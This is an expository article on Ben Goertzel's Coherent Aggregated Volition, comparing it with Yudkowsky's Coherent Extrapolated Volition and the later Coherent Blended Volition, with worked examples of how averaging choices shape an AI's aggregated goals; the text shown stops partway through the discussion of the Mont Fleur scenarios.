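# Coherent Aggregated Volition: Ben Goertzel's alternative to Coherent Extrapolated Volition

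## Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal and Goertzel's objections to it

Coherent Aggregated Volition (CAV) is a proposal for choosing the goals of a very powerful artificial intelligence. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel published it on his blog in March 2010. He suggested taking the goals and beliefs that people actually hold and looking for one consistent set close to them. He presented CAV as a simpler variant of Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Under CEV, an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had matured further. In 2012 Goertzel and his co-author Joel Pitt reworked CAV into Coherent Blended Volition (CBV), in which people arrive at shared values through structured discussion.

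CEV and CAV both address what an AI far more capable than people should aim at. *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (Goertzel, 2010) separates this question from two others about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. An AGI needs an architecture that makes it likely to pursue its goals rationally, a goal system that keeps to the spirit of its original goals even as it rewrites its own code, and goals that would benefit people if it kept them and pursued them well. CEV and CAV deal only with the third requirement, and even a perfect answer to it would be useless if the AGI did not meet the other two.

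Yudkowsky and Goertzel each considered another problem harder than choosing an AI's goals. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, ranked that choice midway in difficulty. He thought it was harder to design any framework for goals that does not wipe out the human species by default. For instance, an AI that learned to make humans smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He thought it was easier, at least in theory, to keep a well-specified goal fixed in a system that modifies itself. Goertzel was more concerned about this last problem and in 2010 called goal stability the main open question. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, was still looking for ways to let an AGI rewrite itself while preserving certain critical properties.

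### How CEV works

An obvious approach to goal content is to write down some good moral principles. Yudkowsky thought this would fail even if the AI followed them faithfully. Suppose, as a simplification, that human values amount to a utility function, a score for outcomes, with many parts:

$$U(x) = U_1(x) + U_2(x) + \dots + U_{245}(x)$$

A programmer who writes ten commandments transfers, at best, rough copies of the first ten parts, and the AI will disregard $U_{11}$ to $U_{245}$. It might, for example, keep everyone safe but take away their liberty. Programmers also have no special moral standing, so Yudkowsky wanted a way to refer the question back to humanity.

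Doing what people request will not work either. Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his *volition*, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is to take box B, because he would have chosen it had he known. A friend who gives him box A follows his request but fails to help him. Even knowing Fred's volition, the friend must still decide whether to tell him the truth, let him look inside, quietly move the diamond, or let him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time.

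The step from decision to volition is tiny in this case. It would be enormous if Fred were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of computers and had to decide how to program a Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for advanced AI that reliably acts for human benefit. Fred would need years of education, and by the end he might reject much of what he now believes. Yudkowsky uses the term *dynamic* for the procedure that takes this step, starting from a model of someone's mind. He described what the dynamic should approximate but not how to build it.

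CEV applies the step to all of humanity, under four conditions:

- *If we knew more.* This is the case of the diamond.
- *If we thought faster.* Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a simple way that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky includes thinking smarter under this heading.
- *If we were more the people we wished we were.* Fred has decided to kill Steve, and says it is because Steve hurts people. A look inside Fred's mind shows that he just hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred in him he would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.
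- *If we had grown up farther together.* People change through contact with one another, so the AI should model that contact too, and not extrapolate each person as if alone in a padded cell.

Two further clauses apply the procedure to itself. It should count only the desires people would want it to count, and it should be able to rewrite or replace itself.

Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far anyone can trust such an extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability. Fred may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and even the best modelling may be unable to improve on that. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he did not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present Fred. At short distance, he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance, he would agree only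 after long education and argument, and at long distance he would find the result incomprehensible. Yudkowsky put the murder of Steve at medium distance. He called the measures ad hoc and expected to replace them.

The other two words in the name, "extrapolated" and "coherent", both figure in the rules for when the AI should act. Where humanity's future depends on decisions that nobody has yet made, the extrapolation does not *converge*, and the AI should leave the options open and wait. Where it does converge, the AI looks for *coherence* between people. This is not a majority vote, because the strength and clarity of preferences count as well as numbers. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled preference of 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to be more willing to prevent things than to promote them. If our very distant future selves will probably prize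 cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow, he thought that was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a fair reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

Yudkowsky expected that billions of people's wishes would conflict less once people had their facts right and had thought longer. He also suggested that the hatreds of hostile groups cancel out, while the goodwill of a Gandhi or a Martin Luther King adds up. This is conjecture, and he allowed that humanity might want nothing coherent, in which case the AI should stop safely rather than force an answer.

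He meant this as a starting process, an "initial dynamic". Once it gave a tolerable estimate of what humanity wants, its main use would be to work out what humanity would want to replace it with. The replacement might be a better extrapolation procedure, a constitution, or no AI at all. The programmers would only have to make the first version good enough for the process to correct itself.

This purpose led Yudkowsky to revise the proposal before he had finished the paper. A system that requires compromise makes compromise very hard to remove, so he made his coherence rules optional, to be kept only if they did not block a move to better rules. He left both versions in the text and warned that he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005. He kept it but narrowed its role. His later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes CEV as the ideal thing to do with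 a superintelligence that its makers already know how to aim at a very complicated target, not as a plan for the first AI anyone builds.

### Goertzel's position and Mijic's five properties

Goertzel had been director of research at the Singularity Institute, the organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded and that published the CEV paper. He was also trying to build AGI as the leader of OpenCog, an open-source project. The organisers of AGI-10, a research conference held in Lugano in March 2010, listed his affiliations as the company Novamente and Xiamen University.

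On the last day of that conference, 8 March, Roko Mijic gave a talk called "Bootstrapping safe AGI goal systems" at a workshop where Goertzel also spoke. AGI-10's online *Conference Schedule* (2009) links the talk to a file named CEV.pdf. Four days later Goertzel published his post, in which he credited Mijic with a clearer framework for CEV. The framework lists five desirable properties of a superintelligence, not all of which Goertzel accepted, and treats CEV as one of many designs that could have them.

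| Property | Meaning | Goertzel's view |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-algorithm | The AI takes most of its goals from human minds while it runs, not from its programmers beforehand | Accepts |
| Factually correct beliefs | The AI corrects desires that rest on false beliefs | Accepts as a bias, not as a strict rule |
| Singleton | A single superintelligence takes control of the whole future | Leaves open |
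| Reflection | The process reflects on preferences and revises them | Accepts |
| Preference aggregation | The process combines the preferences of a whole group | Accepts |

In a later survey, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) list the same five properties in nearly the same words but attribute them to Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010), which presents Yudkowsky's idea as an approach to machine ethics. Both attributions may be accurate, since Tarleton could have taken the list from Mijic or the two could have shared a source. Goertzel attended the workshop where Mijic spoke and was writing within days of the talk, so there is little doubt that his version came from Mijic, though it is less certain who first drew up the list.

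Goertzel's objection to CEV starts with his doubt about factual correctness. Correcting Fred about the boxes is easy because he wants the diamond whichever box he thinks it is in. But Goertzel argued that when a false belief has shaped someone's goals for years, it is hard to predict how they would react to the truth, partly because their reaction depends on how everyone around them reacts. He thought even a superintelligence might find this hard.

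### The case of Fred and Susie

Goertzel's complaint about paternalism starts from Yudkowsky's murder example, which he rewrote to be about a marriage. Fred decides to marry Susie because, he says, she is smart and sexy. The AI looks into his mind and finds that he believes sex appeal is never a good reason to marry, and that he hopes one day to become a being that feels no lust. It also finds that Susie attracts him because she reminds him of his mother. If that attraction were reduced, Fred would be disgusted at his earlier self. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, then, Fred's volition does not include marrying Susie.

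Goertzel wrote that he would be "extremely wary" of any being that reached such a conclusion about him and imposed it as what he really wanted, and he supposed that most people would feel the same. For his own proposal he returned to the everyday meaning of volition, roughly what a person chooses, and accepted that in this sense Fred's volition is to kill Steve and marry Susie.

The swap makes a good test because Susie's case has no victim to protect, so the extrapolation alone has to justify any interference. In Fred's case, anyone can refuse to help with the murder without a theory of his deeper wishes. Yudkowsky said that he would refuse regardless, and that he had raised the case only to ask whether killing Steve would count as helping Fred.

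One passage in Yudkowsky's paper sounds much like Goertzel. Yudkowsky wrote that a person helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at it and have an evolved tendency to meddle in others' lives for the others' good. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. This answers Goertzel less well than it appears to, because Yudkowsky applied the rule only to humans dealing with humans. He added that "different precautions apply" to a genie, and he saw little moral difference between shooting Fred and giving him a genie that grants a fatal wish because Fred has ordered it to stop arguing, which suggests that a genie should not always defer to him.

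A better reply is that CEV would act on what extrapolated humanity coherently wants, and humanity is unlikely to have a strong, united wish about Fred's wedding. Yudkowsky hoped that people would choose a small set of background rules for the world and leave the details of individual lives alone. As with the boxes, a correct finding about Fred's volition doesn't settle what to do about it, and letting him make his own mistake was one of the listed options.

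None of this is a guarantee, however. Yudkowsky kept the hands-off rule out of the initial dynamic because it was his own guess about what people would want. When a reader, Christian Rovner, objected that CEV could coerce individuals, Yudkowsky agreed, and granted that an extrapolated 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He argued that a collective process can later hand control to individuals, but a process that begins with individual control can never be changed back. He thought that writing in a bill of rights would replace humanity's judgement with the programmers'. As a safeguard, he offered a possible "Last Judge", a person who would review the predicted outcome and either approve it or switch the AI off.

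Yudkowsky also guessed that it would harm people if a CEV argued with them or showed them its reasoning, since they should work out their own philosophies. Such a CEV would not lecture people as Goertzel imagined, but Fred would have even less chance to contest a decision about his life. So Goertzel's objection fails as a prediction that CEV would manage people's marriages. But Yudkowsky did not deny that CEV permits an AI to override people without their consent, and that part of the objection still holds.

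### Many future Freds

Goertzel also doubted that there is a single extrapolated Fred. If Fred has inconsistent sides, he could grow into many different people, depending on what happens to him and on the sometimes chaotic workings of his own mind. One could define the extrapolated Fred as the average of these people, but different kinds of average may give different answers. It is also unclear whether the present Fred would regard any of them as himself.

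Yudkowsky had seen both difficulties. He wrote that Fred's possible future selves would probably program different AIs, and he asked whether today's Fred would recognise any of them. Spread is his measure of this problem. The AI would estimate a range of outcomes instead of averaging them, act where they mostly agree and leave the rest open. Populations may also be easier to predict than individuals. An AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated humanity would accept some proposition, without knowing what Fred would say. Yudkowsky thought this might be enough for "emergency first aid" to civilisation, though he conceded that too much spread would rule out CEV as a solution. Unpredictability by itself therefore makes CEV do less, or nothing, rather than act on an arbitrary Fred.

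The problem with averages is more fundamental because it concerns the procedure rather than the person being extrapolated. Someone has to decide how far to extrapolate, in what order to apply the conditions, and how heavily to discount for distance. Goertzel suspected that CEV, if stated precisely, would have many such free parameters, and that the setting of one could decide whether Fred "really" wants to marry Susie. Yudkowsky conceded much of this. He allowed that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final ones, and was content with any that left humanity in a good place to live. If the first attempt gave an unacceptable result, he would let the programmers try perhaps three in all, but he regarded trying many more to get an answer they liked as gerrymandering. Sotala and Yampolskiy see the same difficulty in value extrapolation generally, since there may be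 several valid ways to define it and no objective grounds for choosing between them. Goertzel was right on this point, but it also counts against CAV, which by his own account has many free parameters, though he considered that a feature.

### Growing up by proxy

Goertzel described his remaining objection as an "uneasy feeling". Part of being human, he wrote, is growing past one's own illusions and inconsistencies. Part of being Fred is finding out for himself that he does not love Susie in the right way. If an AI works this out in advance and arranges the world accordingly, Fred loses something even if the AI is correct. Goertzel also wondered whether a mind with every inconsistency resolved would still feel human.

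Moral growth was one of Yudkowsky's main reasons for extrapolating. He pointed out that racial segregation on American buses was within living memory, and asked what present custom would look as bad to people a little further on. An AI that served only current opinion would help keep such customs going. He also wanted people to keep growing themselves. CEV was meant to give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", and as people became wiser, their actual votes would gradually replace the extrapolation.

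In CEV, the AI predicts how people would grow, and people also continue to grow themselves. This continued growth answers the charge that CEV would end human development. But the two conflict whenever the AI acts on a prediction, because people then lose the chance to learn the lesson themselves. That loss is easy to accept when the lesson is that slavery is wrong, because other people suffer until it is learned. Goertzel's unease is much harder to dismiss when the lesson is that Fred should not have married Susie, because the harm involved in learning it falls mostly on the people who made the choice. He preferred an AI whose goals summarise people as they are and change as they change, and he accepted that such goals would probably carry over more of humanity's bad side than CEV would.

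## How Coherent Aggregated Volition was meant to work (2010)

Coherent Aggregated Volition was meant to give an AI goals that summarise people as they are, which requires turning billions of conflicting outlooks into a single set of goals. Goertzel treated this as a search problem, in which the AI compares possible combinations of goals and beliefs and adopts one that is consistent, compact, well supported by evidence and close to what people already want and believe.

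### Goal and belief sets

Goertzel called such a combination a *gobs* (plural "gobses"), short for "goal and belief set". He thought looking at goals alone was no use, because what a goal means in practice usually depends on beliefs. For example, two people may both want a healthy river but disagree about what to do because only one thinks the mill upstream is poisoning it.

In Goertzel's account, a gobs can be inconsistent, and an observer can interpret one person as holding several gobses, each to some degree. This is realistic, but it makes a gobs partly a matter of interpretation, so two observers with the same facts about Fred might describe his gobs differently.

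A *gobs metric* measures how far apart two gobses are. The simplest one counts the questions on which they differ. People may disagree about the metric too, since one person may think a difference over religion outweighs a hundred differences over taxes. Goertzel expected people's metrics to differ less than their gobses. He suggested choosing the metric the same way as the goals, by looking for a compact one that is close on average to the metrics people hold. But that requires a measure of distance between metrics, and for this he would assume a default. He wrote that going any further would be overkill. So at some point the designers have to make a choice that doesn't come from the population.

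### The four criteria

In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, the AI looks for a gobs that does as well as possible on four criteria:

- *Logical consistency*: the goals and beliefs do not contradict one another.
- *Compactness*: a short computational description can express the whole set.
- *Average similarity*: the set is close, by the chosen metric, to the gobses in the population.
- *Evidence*: the beliefs in the set have good support.

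The "coherent" in the name refers to consistency and compactness, and "aggregated volition" refers to similarity. The evidence criterion is Goertzel's softer version of requiring beliefs to be factually correct. A belief gets more credit the better the evidence supports it, so a popular but doubtful belief can survive if the other criteria favour it strongly enough.

One way to combine the criteria is a weighted score for each candidate gobs $g$:

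$$\text{Score}(g) = w_L L(g) + w_K K(g) + w_S S(g) + w_E E(g)$$

Here $L$ is consistency, $K$ compactness, $S$ similarity and $E$ evidence, and the weights $w$ set how much each counts. This is only one reading of the proposal. Goertzel also allowed for a Pareto optimum, which is a gobs that cannot do better on one criterion without doing worse on another. That removes the need for weights, but there are usually many Pareto optima, and someone still has to pick one.

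The criteria can conflict. The easiest way to make a description of what people care about more compact is to leave some of it out, which is the danger in Yudkowsky's warning about the 245 parts of human value. The similarity criterion discourages such omissions, since each one moves the result further from the people who care about the missing part. How much is left out depends on how the criteria are weighted. In the comments under the post, Ed Porter asked Goertzel to say more about the value of keeping a healthy variety of goals and beliefs. David Hart thought that only experiments could show whether an AGI can hold several different gobses at once and stay mentally healthy.

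### What Goertzel left open

Goertzel listed several "free parameters" that anyone who built CAV would have to settle:

- how to average the distances between the candidate and people's gobses
- which computational model to use in measuring compactness
- which logical formalism to use in checking consistency
- how to measure evidence
- how to combine the four criteria
- which algorithm to use for the search

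The kind of average sounds like a technicality. Goertzel mentioned "p'th-power" averages, in which the AI raises each person's distance to some power $p$ before averaging:

$$D_p(g) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(g, g_i)^p\right)^{1/p}$$

In this formula, $d(g, g_i)$ is the distance from the candidate to person $i$'s gobs, and a smaller $D_p$ means greater similarity. When $p = 1$, $D_p$ is the ordinary mean of these distances. Raising $p$ gives more weight to the people whose views are furthest from the candidate.

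Goertzel gave no worked example, so this one is invented. Three agents answer yes (1) or no (0) to three statements: "the mill poisons the river", "close the mill" and "keep the mill's jobs". Agent A answers (1,1,0), B answers (0,0,1) and C answers (1,1,1). Closing the mill would end the jobs, so C's gobs is inconsistent, which CAV allows.

A majority vote on each statement gives (1,1,1), the same impossible combination that C wants. Six candidates are consistent. The table gives each one's distance from the three agents, which is the number of answers that differ. These distances leave out compactness, and the example treats the evidence about the river as evenly balanced.

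| Candidate | Distance from A, B, C | Sum | Sum of squares | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0): poison, close | 0, 3, 1 | 4 | 10 | 2.73 |
| (1,0,1): poison, keep jobs | 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 6 | 3.41 |
| (0,0,1): no poison, keep jobs | 3, 0, 2 | 5 | 13 | 3.15 |
| (0,1,0): no poison, close | 1, 2, 2 | 5 | 9 | 3.83 |
| (1,0,0): poison, neither | 1, 2, 2 | 5 | 9 | 3.83 |
| (0,0,0): no poison, neither | 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 14 | 4.15 |

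With the ordinary mean, (1,1,0) and (1,0,1) tie at 4/3. If the AI instead raises the distances to a power $p$ above 1, such as by squaring them, (1,0,1) wins and the mill stays open, while any power between 0 and 1, such as a square root, makes (1,1,0) win and closes it. Closing the mill matches A perfectly but gives B nothing, which squaring penalises heavily. The designer's choice of $p$ therefore determines how far the group may disregard the person who loses most.

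The example also treats consistency as a strict rule. If consistency were one of four weighted criteria, the impossible (1,1,1) might win, because its mean distance is only 1.

Goertzel called the open parameters "a feature not a bug". He saw CAV as a general approach that thoughtful people or AGIs could use to produce a family of human-friendly goal sets, rather than a recipe with one correct output. Different groups might argue for different settings, and someone could vary the settings on purpose to create a population of AIs with somewhat different goals. He thought any of these goal sets would be better than goals that made no attempt to benefit people broadly.

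That defence is fair if all the settings give tolerable results and people disagree only about which is best. It is weaker if one AI will dominate, because then one group's settings apply to everyone. Tim Tyler, another commenter, asked whether CAV was meant for a benevolent government that held all its citizens in equal regard, and whether that was likely. Goertzel declined to estimate the odds, but said he could easily imagine a private organisation building a very powerful AGI, giving it goals based on CAV, and then reaching an agreement with governments. In that case the organisation would probably have chosen $p$ before anyone else had a say.

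Porter doubted that aggregation would get far on the scale of a whole society until people became collectively more intelligent. Goertzel replied that a powerful AGI running CAV could produce something valuable from people as they were, because "all the common human gobses are actually pretty damn similar" compared with other possible gobses. This is probably true, and it matters if the worry is an AI with utterly alien goals. It helps less with disputes between people such as A, B and C, who are all recognisably human but still disagree about the mill.

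### Desires that matter more to some people

Porter also raised the issue of how important different goals are, both to individuals and across the population. He wrote that people commonly think it fair for a desire very important to a minority to sometimes outweigh an opposing desire that matters less to the majority. Simply counting differences ignores this, because it treats B's attachment to the jobs as no more important than B's opinion about the river.

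Hart guessed that Goertzel intended importance to be part of CAV and would add it in later versions, since importance was already a basic variable in the design of OpenCog. Goertzel said only that Porter's points belonged in a more detailed write-up and that the post was just a sketch.

The repair is simple to write down. Suppose the jobs count double for B. With the ordinary mean, the tie breaks and the mill stays open, because closing it now gives a total distance of 5, against 4 for keeping it open. With square roots, the mill still closes, because closing it gives 3 and keeping it open gives 3.41. The effect of weighting a desire by its importance therefore depends on which average is used, so the two have to be chosen together. Justifying the figure of two is much harder. The AI would need a common scale for how much different people care, and it would have to allow for people who exaggerate.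 CEV has the same difficulty, since it also counts the strength of people's preferences.

### Repairing inconsistent beliefs

Goertzel's one piece of experimental evidence came from PLN, a probabilistic reasoning system. In some experiments, he started with an inconsistent set of beliefs and tried to repair it by replacing one belief at a time with another that fitted better with the rest. Sometimes the final set was very different from the original, even when a consistent set existed that was quite close to the original by any common-sense measure.

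This could happen because each replacement only has to fit the beliefs held at the time, including ones that earlier repairs have already changed, and nothing in the process keeps the result close to the starting point. In CAV, the similarity criterion discourages such drift, because a distant solution scores badly even if it is perfectly consistent.

Goertzel thought the lesson applied to CEV, though he said the two processes were not identical. CEV might happen to reach a gobs that also solved the CAV problem. But even if a good solution was available nearby, CEV might fail to converge or end up far from anything people now believe.

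In the post, Goertzel does not report how many belief sets he tried, how large they were, how often the repairs ended far from the original beliefs or how he measured the distance. His observation shows that this can happen with one method of repair, but not how often it would happen with CEV. Moving far from the starting point is only a fault if the aim was to stay close, and Yudkowsky wanted CEV to allow for changes as large as the hunter-gatherer's. The PLN result is more worrying when a large change is unnecessary because the person could have become consistent by changing very little.

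### From simple agents to brain scans

Goertzel thought a major advantage of CAV was that someone could try a small version right away. He proposed using agents controlled by OpenCog, or even simpler ones whose goals and beliefs are explicit statements in propositional logic, like the answers about the mill. He wrote that the results might not carry over to humans or to highly intelligent AGIs, but that researchers would learn something about the process. Hart expected such experiments to yield much practical knowledge about AGI goal systems.

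Researchers could use a prototype to generate thousands of artificial populations and test how often a different average changes the outcome, or whether the search settles on a poor solution when a better one exists. But the number of possible combinations grows quickly as statements are added. Three yes-or-no statements allow 8 combinations, 30 allow about a billion, and 300 allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Any realistic version would have to search without checking every candidate, and Goertzel acknowledged that CAV was complicated and would need a lot of computation.

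Using artificial agents also avoids the problem of finding out people's gobses, which Goertzel looked to neuroscience to solve. He thought that once scientists understood the brain well and could scan it non-invasively, powerful computers might be able to run some variant of CAV on the whole human population. Based on projections by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and others, he suggested that this might happen within a few decades. He doubted that CEV would ever be realistic on that scale.

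If an observer can interpret one person as holding several gobses, even a perfect brain scan would not be enough to identify that person's gobs. The AI would also need a rule for deriving a gobs from a brain state, and Goertzel did not offer one.

Tyler asked what would happen if intelligent machines arrived long before the scanners. Goertzel replied that an AGI generally disposed to please people might develop the scanning technology itself and then use it to carry out CAV. Tyler answered that this assumed the main problem was already solved, because if the first AGI is safe and helpful, later improvements are easy. Goertzel agreed that getting the first AGI right was the hard problem and said he was finishing a book about it.

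Tyler was right. If CAV can only be used once an AGI already wants to please people, it cannot be what makes that AGI safe. The AGI could instead use CAV to find out more exactly what people want. CEV took on a similar role in its later restatement.

### Hatred that many people share

In March 2010 Goertzel criticised CEV using the example of Fred, who wants to kill Steve, but he never explained what CAV would do about such a wish. In a 2011 online discussion, a critic took up this issue and argued that CAV would destroy the world because it includes people's wishes for the death of other groups unmodified, whereas CEV would not.

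Another participant asked how anyone knew that CEV would remove such wishes. The claim seemed to depend on people outgrowing hatred if they had enough time, and nobody had shown that they would. The critic largely conceded this, since Yudkowsky had never specified the extrapolation, and some versions would probably remove the hatred while others would not. But the critic maintained that Goertzel had chosen to leave people's wishes unchanged, and that this was one of the versions that fail. The other participant replied that if looking into human minds does not reliably exclude disastrous values, CEV may be no safer than the hand-written moral theories it was supposed to improve on, and people would need a third approach.

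The word "unmodified" describes only CAV's inputs, because the four criteria determine which wishes remain in the output. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, give the example of a man called Bob Jones, who often has a strong desire to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be nonviolent. CEV would exclude this desire because of Bob's aspiration, while CAV would exclude it because it is "assumedly uncommon" and would not be part of the most compact, coherent and consistent model of human values.

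This works for Bob, but only because few people share his desire. Suppose that a fraction $s$ of the population wants to harm some group, and that the AI uses the ordinary mean and counts differing answers. Including the wish puts the result at odds with $1-s$ of the population on that question, and leaving it out puts the result at odds with $s$. In the weighted score, the wish therefore drops out only if

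$$w_L\,\Delta L + w_K\,\Delta K + w_E\,\Delta E > w_S\,(2s-1)$$

where each $\Delta$ is the improvement in consistency, compactness or evidence from leaving it out. When $s$ is close to zero, as with the Martians, the right-hand side is negative, and the wish goes even if dropping it improves nothing else. When $s$ is 0.8, similarity favours the hatred and the other criteria have to overcome it.

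CAV's criteria might sometimes filter out hatred of a group. Most people who hate a group also believe that it is wrong to hurt the innocent, and they reconcile the two by making an exception for that group. The exception makes the set of goals and beliefs less compact, so CAV has some tendency to drop it and keep the general principle. Hatred also often rests on a false belief, such as that the group is poisoning the wells, and the evidence criterion counts against such beliefs.

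But the evidence criterion applies to beliefs, and a goal can outlast the belief that produced it. Suppose conclusive evidence shows that the mill is harmless, so only the candidates that begin with 0 remain. If the AI squares the distances, the best of these is (0,1,0), and the AI closes a mill it knows is harmless. To avoid this, the gobses would have to include the fact that A and C wanted the mill closed only because of the poison. The consistency criterion could then rule out closing it, and the jobs would stay. Similarly, correcting a slander removes the hatred only where the hatred still depends on the slander.

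Goertzel suggested that it might help if the AI used only the gobses that people display in a reflective frame of mind, which would exclude anyone in a state of rage or mania. He also thought it would be a good idea to teach people to reflect on their goals and beliefs before applying CAV. But he admitted that this fell far short of the reflection in CEV, and it would not address hatred that people hold calmly.

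So the critic was right about hatred that is widespread, calm and independent of any false belief. CEV has no proven answer to it either. If Fred endorsed his hatred and wished he hated Steve more, making him more like the person he wished to be could strengthen that hatred. But CEV includes a safeguard that CAV lacks. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a commentary on CEV, quotes Yudkowsky's rule that "it should be easier to counter coherence than to create coherence". A strong and clear objection from the intended victims would therefore carry more weight than their numbers alone would give it.

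A designer could give CAV something similar. Suppose ten agents agree about everything except whether to persecute the tenth, which the other nine favour. The question matters four times as much to the tenth agent as to each of the others. If the AI picks the option with the smallest sum of distances, it chooses persecution, because the total is 4 for persecution and 9 for sparing the victim. If it squares the distances first, the total for persecution rises to 16, so it spares the victim. With nineteen persecutors, however, the total for sparing the victim is 19, and the AI chooses persecution again. The designer could raise the power further, but then the designer's opposition to persecution would decide the outcome, rather than the population's goals.

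## The change to Coherent Blended Volition (2012)

CAV left a lot to its designers, whose choice of average could decide whether a majority got to persecute a minority. Two years later, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Joel Pitt proposed that people should work out their shared goals themselves, an approach they called Coherent Blended Volition (CBV).

Most of that paper is about other topics. Its nine proposals include teaching an AGI ethics through example and practice, giving it stable goals, and keeping the early stages of its self-improvement slow. Goertzel and Pitt define CBV in the introduction and return to it when discussing two of the proposals. These are to link AGI closely to the "Global Brain" (people, computers and the internet working as a single system) and to help people with opposed views reach a consensus.

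Goertzel and Pitt thought that nobody could guarantee Friendliness. A proof would need major advances in mathematics, a formal definition of Friendliness and perhaps a formal model of the physical world. They aimed only to make a Friendly AGI "significantly more likely than not", and they admitted that nobody could quantify how much their proposals would help. CBV was one possible source for an AGI's top-level goals, from which it would derive all its others. The OpenCog characters they were testing had simpler goals, such as maintaining their energy and seeking company.

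### Blends, averages and votes

Goertzel and Pitt changed the name because people easily took "aggregated" to mean "averaged", which they said they had never intended. The misreading was partly understandable, since one of the four criteria in 2010 was average similarity, but CAV averaged only distances, not the opinions themselves.

A *conceptual blend* is a new idea made from selected essential parts of several others. Goertzel and Pitt took this concept from Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner's book *The Way We Think* (2002). A houseboat, for example, has the rooms of a house and the hull of a boat but no foundations, and it is not halfway between the two. A good blend is compact, resembles each of its sources and makes sense as a whole.

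In the dispute over the mill, A wanted it closed, B wanted to keep the jobs, and a vote on each statement gave C's impossible combination of the two. Splitting the difference between A and B might mean opening the mill every other week, which would leave half the poison in the river and cut the workers' pay in half. If the three talked and found that A mainly cares about clean water and B about steady work, they might agree to keep the mill open and fit filters. B, who never believed the mill was poisoning the river, may still think the filters are a waste of money, and A would have given up on closing the mill. But each would keep what mattered most to them.

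Filters were not among the eight combinations of answers the algorithm could choose from. CAV could have found them with a longer list of statements, but someone would have had to think of filters first, and conversation is a good way to come up with such options. Filters work here only because A wanted the mill closed for the sake of the river. If A wanted it gone because it stands on a family grave, they would not help. Only A can say which reason is the real one, so Goertzel and Pitt required that the people involved agree that the blend includes enough of their own views.

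### Gathering and blending people's values

In 2010 Goertzel had hoped that brain scans would reveal people's goals and beliefs. By 2012 he and Pitt were content for researchers to ask people questions and record their reactions to real and imaginary moral problems. Researchers could also draw on Wikipedia, software that measures the mood of social media posts, and public drafting tools like the wiki that New Zealand's police used in 2007 to let people help write a new Policing Act. Players of online games could train AI characters by responding to how they behave. These methods would over-represent people who like to comment online, and the material they collect would still need to be blended.

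Goertzel and Pitt did not expect the internet as it was to do the blending. They complained that it lets people seek out others who already agree with them, that short posts encourage skimming and insults, and that personalised search results rarely challenge anyone. They wanted long exchanges about difficult subjects, feelings included, between people who would not normally meet. They suggested several ways to arrange this:

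- *Joint scenarios.* People who disagree imagine possible futures together in great detail. This should build trust, get them away from abstract slogans and produce ideas that neither side would have had alone.
- *Moderated exchange.* A moderator removes insults so that people feel safe enough to say what they think. If they still disagree at the end, they at least know where their values differ. An AGI could be the moderator.
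- *A Delphi process.* Experts submit their views anonymously, a facilitator summarises them, and the experts respond in further rounds. With an AGI as facilitator, many more people could take part. The AGI could also select participants with divergent views and pick out conflicts for the next round.

They also imagined a form of direct democracy in which an AGI would handle minor questions using a profile of each person's beliefs. People could always step in on contentious questions, and the AGI would bring opponents together to discuss them at length.

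A facilitator that selects the participants and writes the summaries has a lot of influence over the result. Goertzel and Pitt assumed that the facilitator would be an AGI with "vast intelligence", yet they wanted the blend ready in time to guide the first very powerful AGIs. The facilitator would therefore have to be trustworthy before it had the goals that the process was supposed to supply. Tyler had pointed out the same circularity in the plan to let an AGI invent the brain scanners. A weaker AI whose summaries people can check would avoid this problem, and later experiments with AI-assisted deliberation used this approach.

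### The South African example

Goertzel and Pitt's main evidence that blending works came from South Africa. They wrote that a method described in Adam Kahane's *Solving Tough Problems* (2004) had helped end apartheid peacefully. Kahane had learned scenario planning at Shell, and in 1991 and 1992 he ran an exercise at Mont Fleur, a conference centre outside Cape Town.

The fullest account is Reos Partners' *Mont Fleur Scenarios* (2005), from a consultancy linked to Kahane. Twenty-two prominent politicians, activists, academics and businessmen took part in a personal capacity. They met for three workshops of three days each and agreed on four stories about what might happen in the country by 2002:

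- *Ostrich*: there is no negotiated settlement, and the government remains unrepresentative.
- *Lame Duck*: there is a settlement, but the transition is slow and indecisive.
- *Icarus*: the transition is quick, but the new government adopts populist economic policies that it cannot sustain.
- *Flight of the Flamingos*: the government's policies are sustainable, and the country moves towards democracy and growth that includes everyone.

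The team published the stories as a newspaper insert and presented them to more than fifty groups. F. W. de Klerk, the leader of the governing National Party, reportedly responded, "I am not an Ostrich." The team behind the Icarus warning included several of the left's most influential economists, which reassured business. Reos Partners also report that at least one party rethought its approach to the constitutional negotiations.

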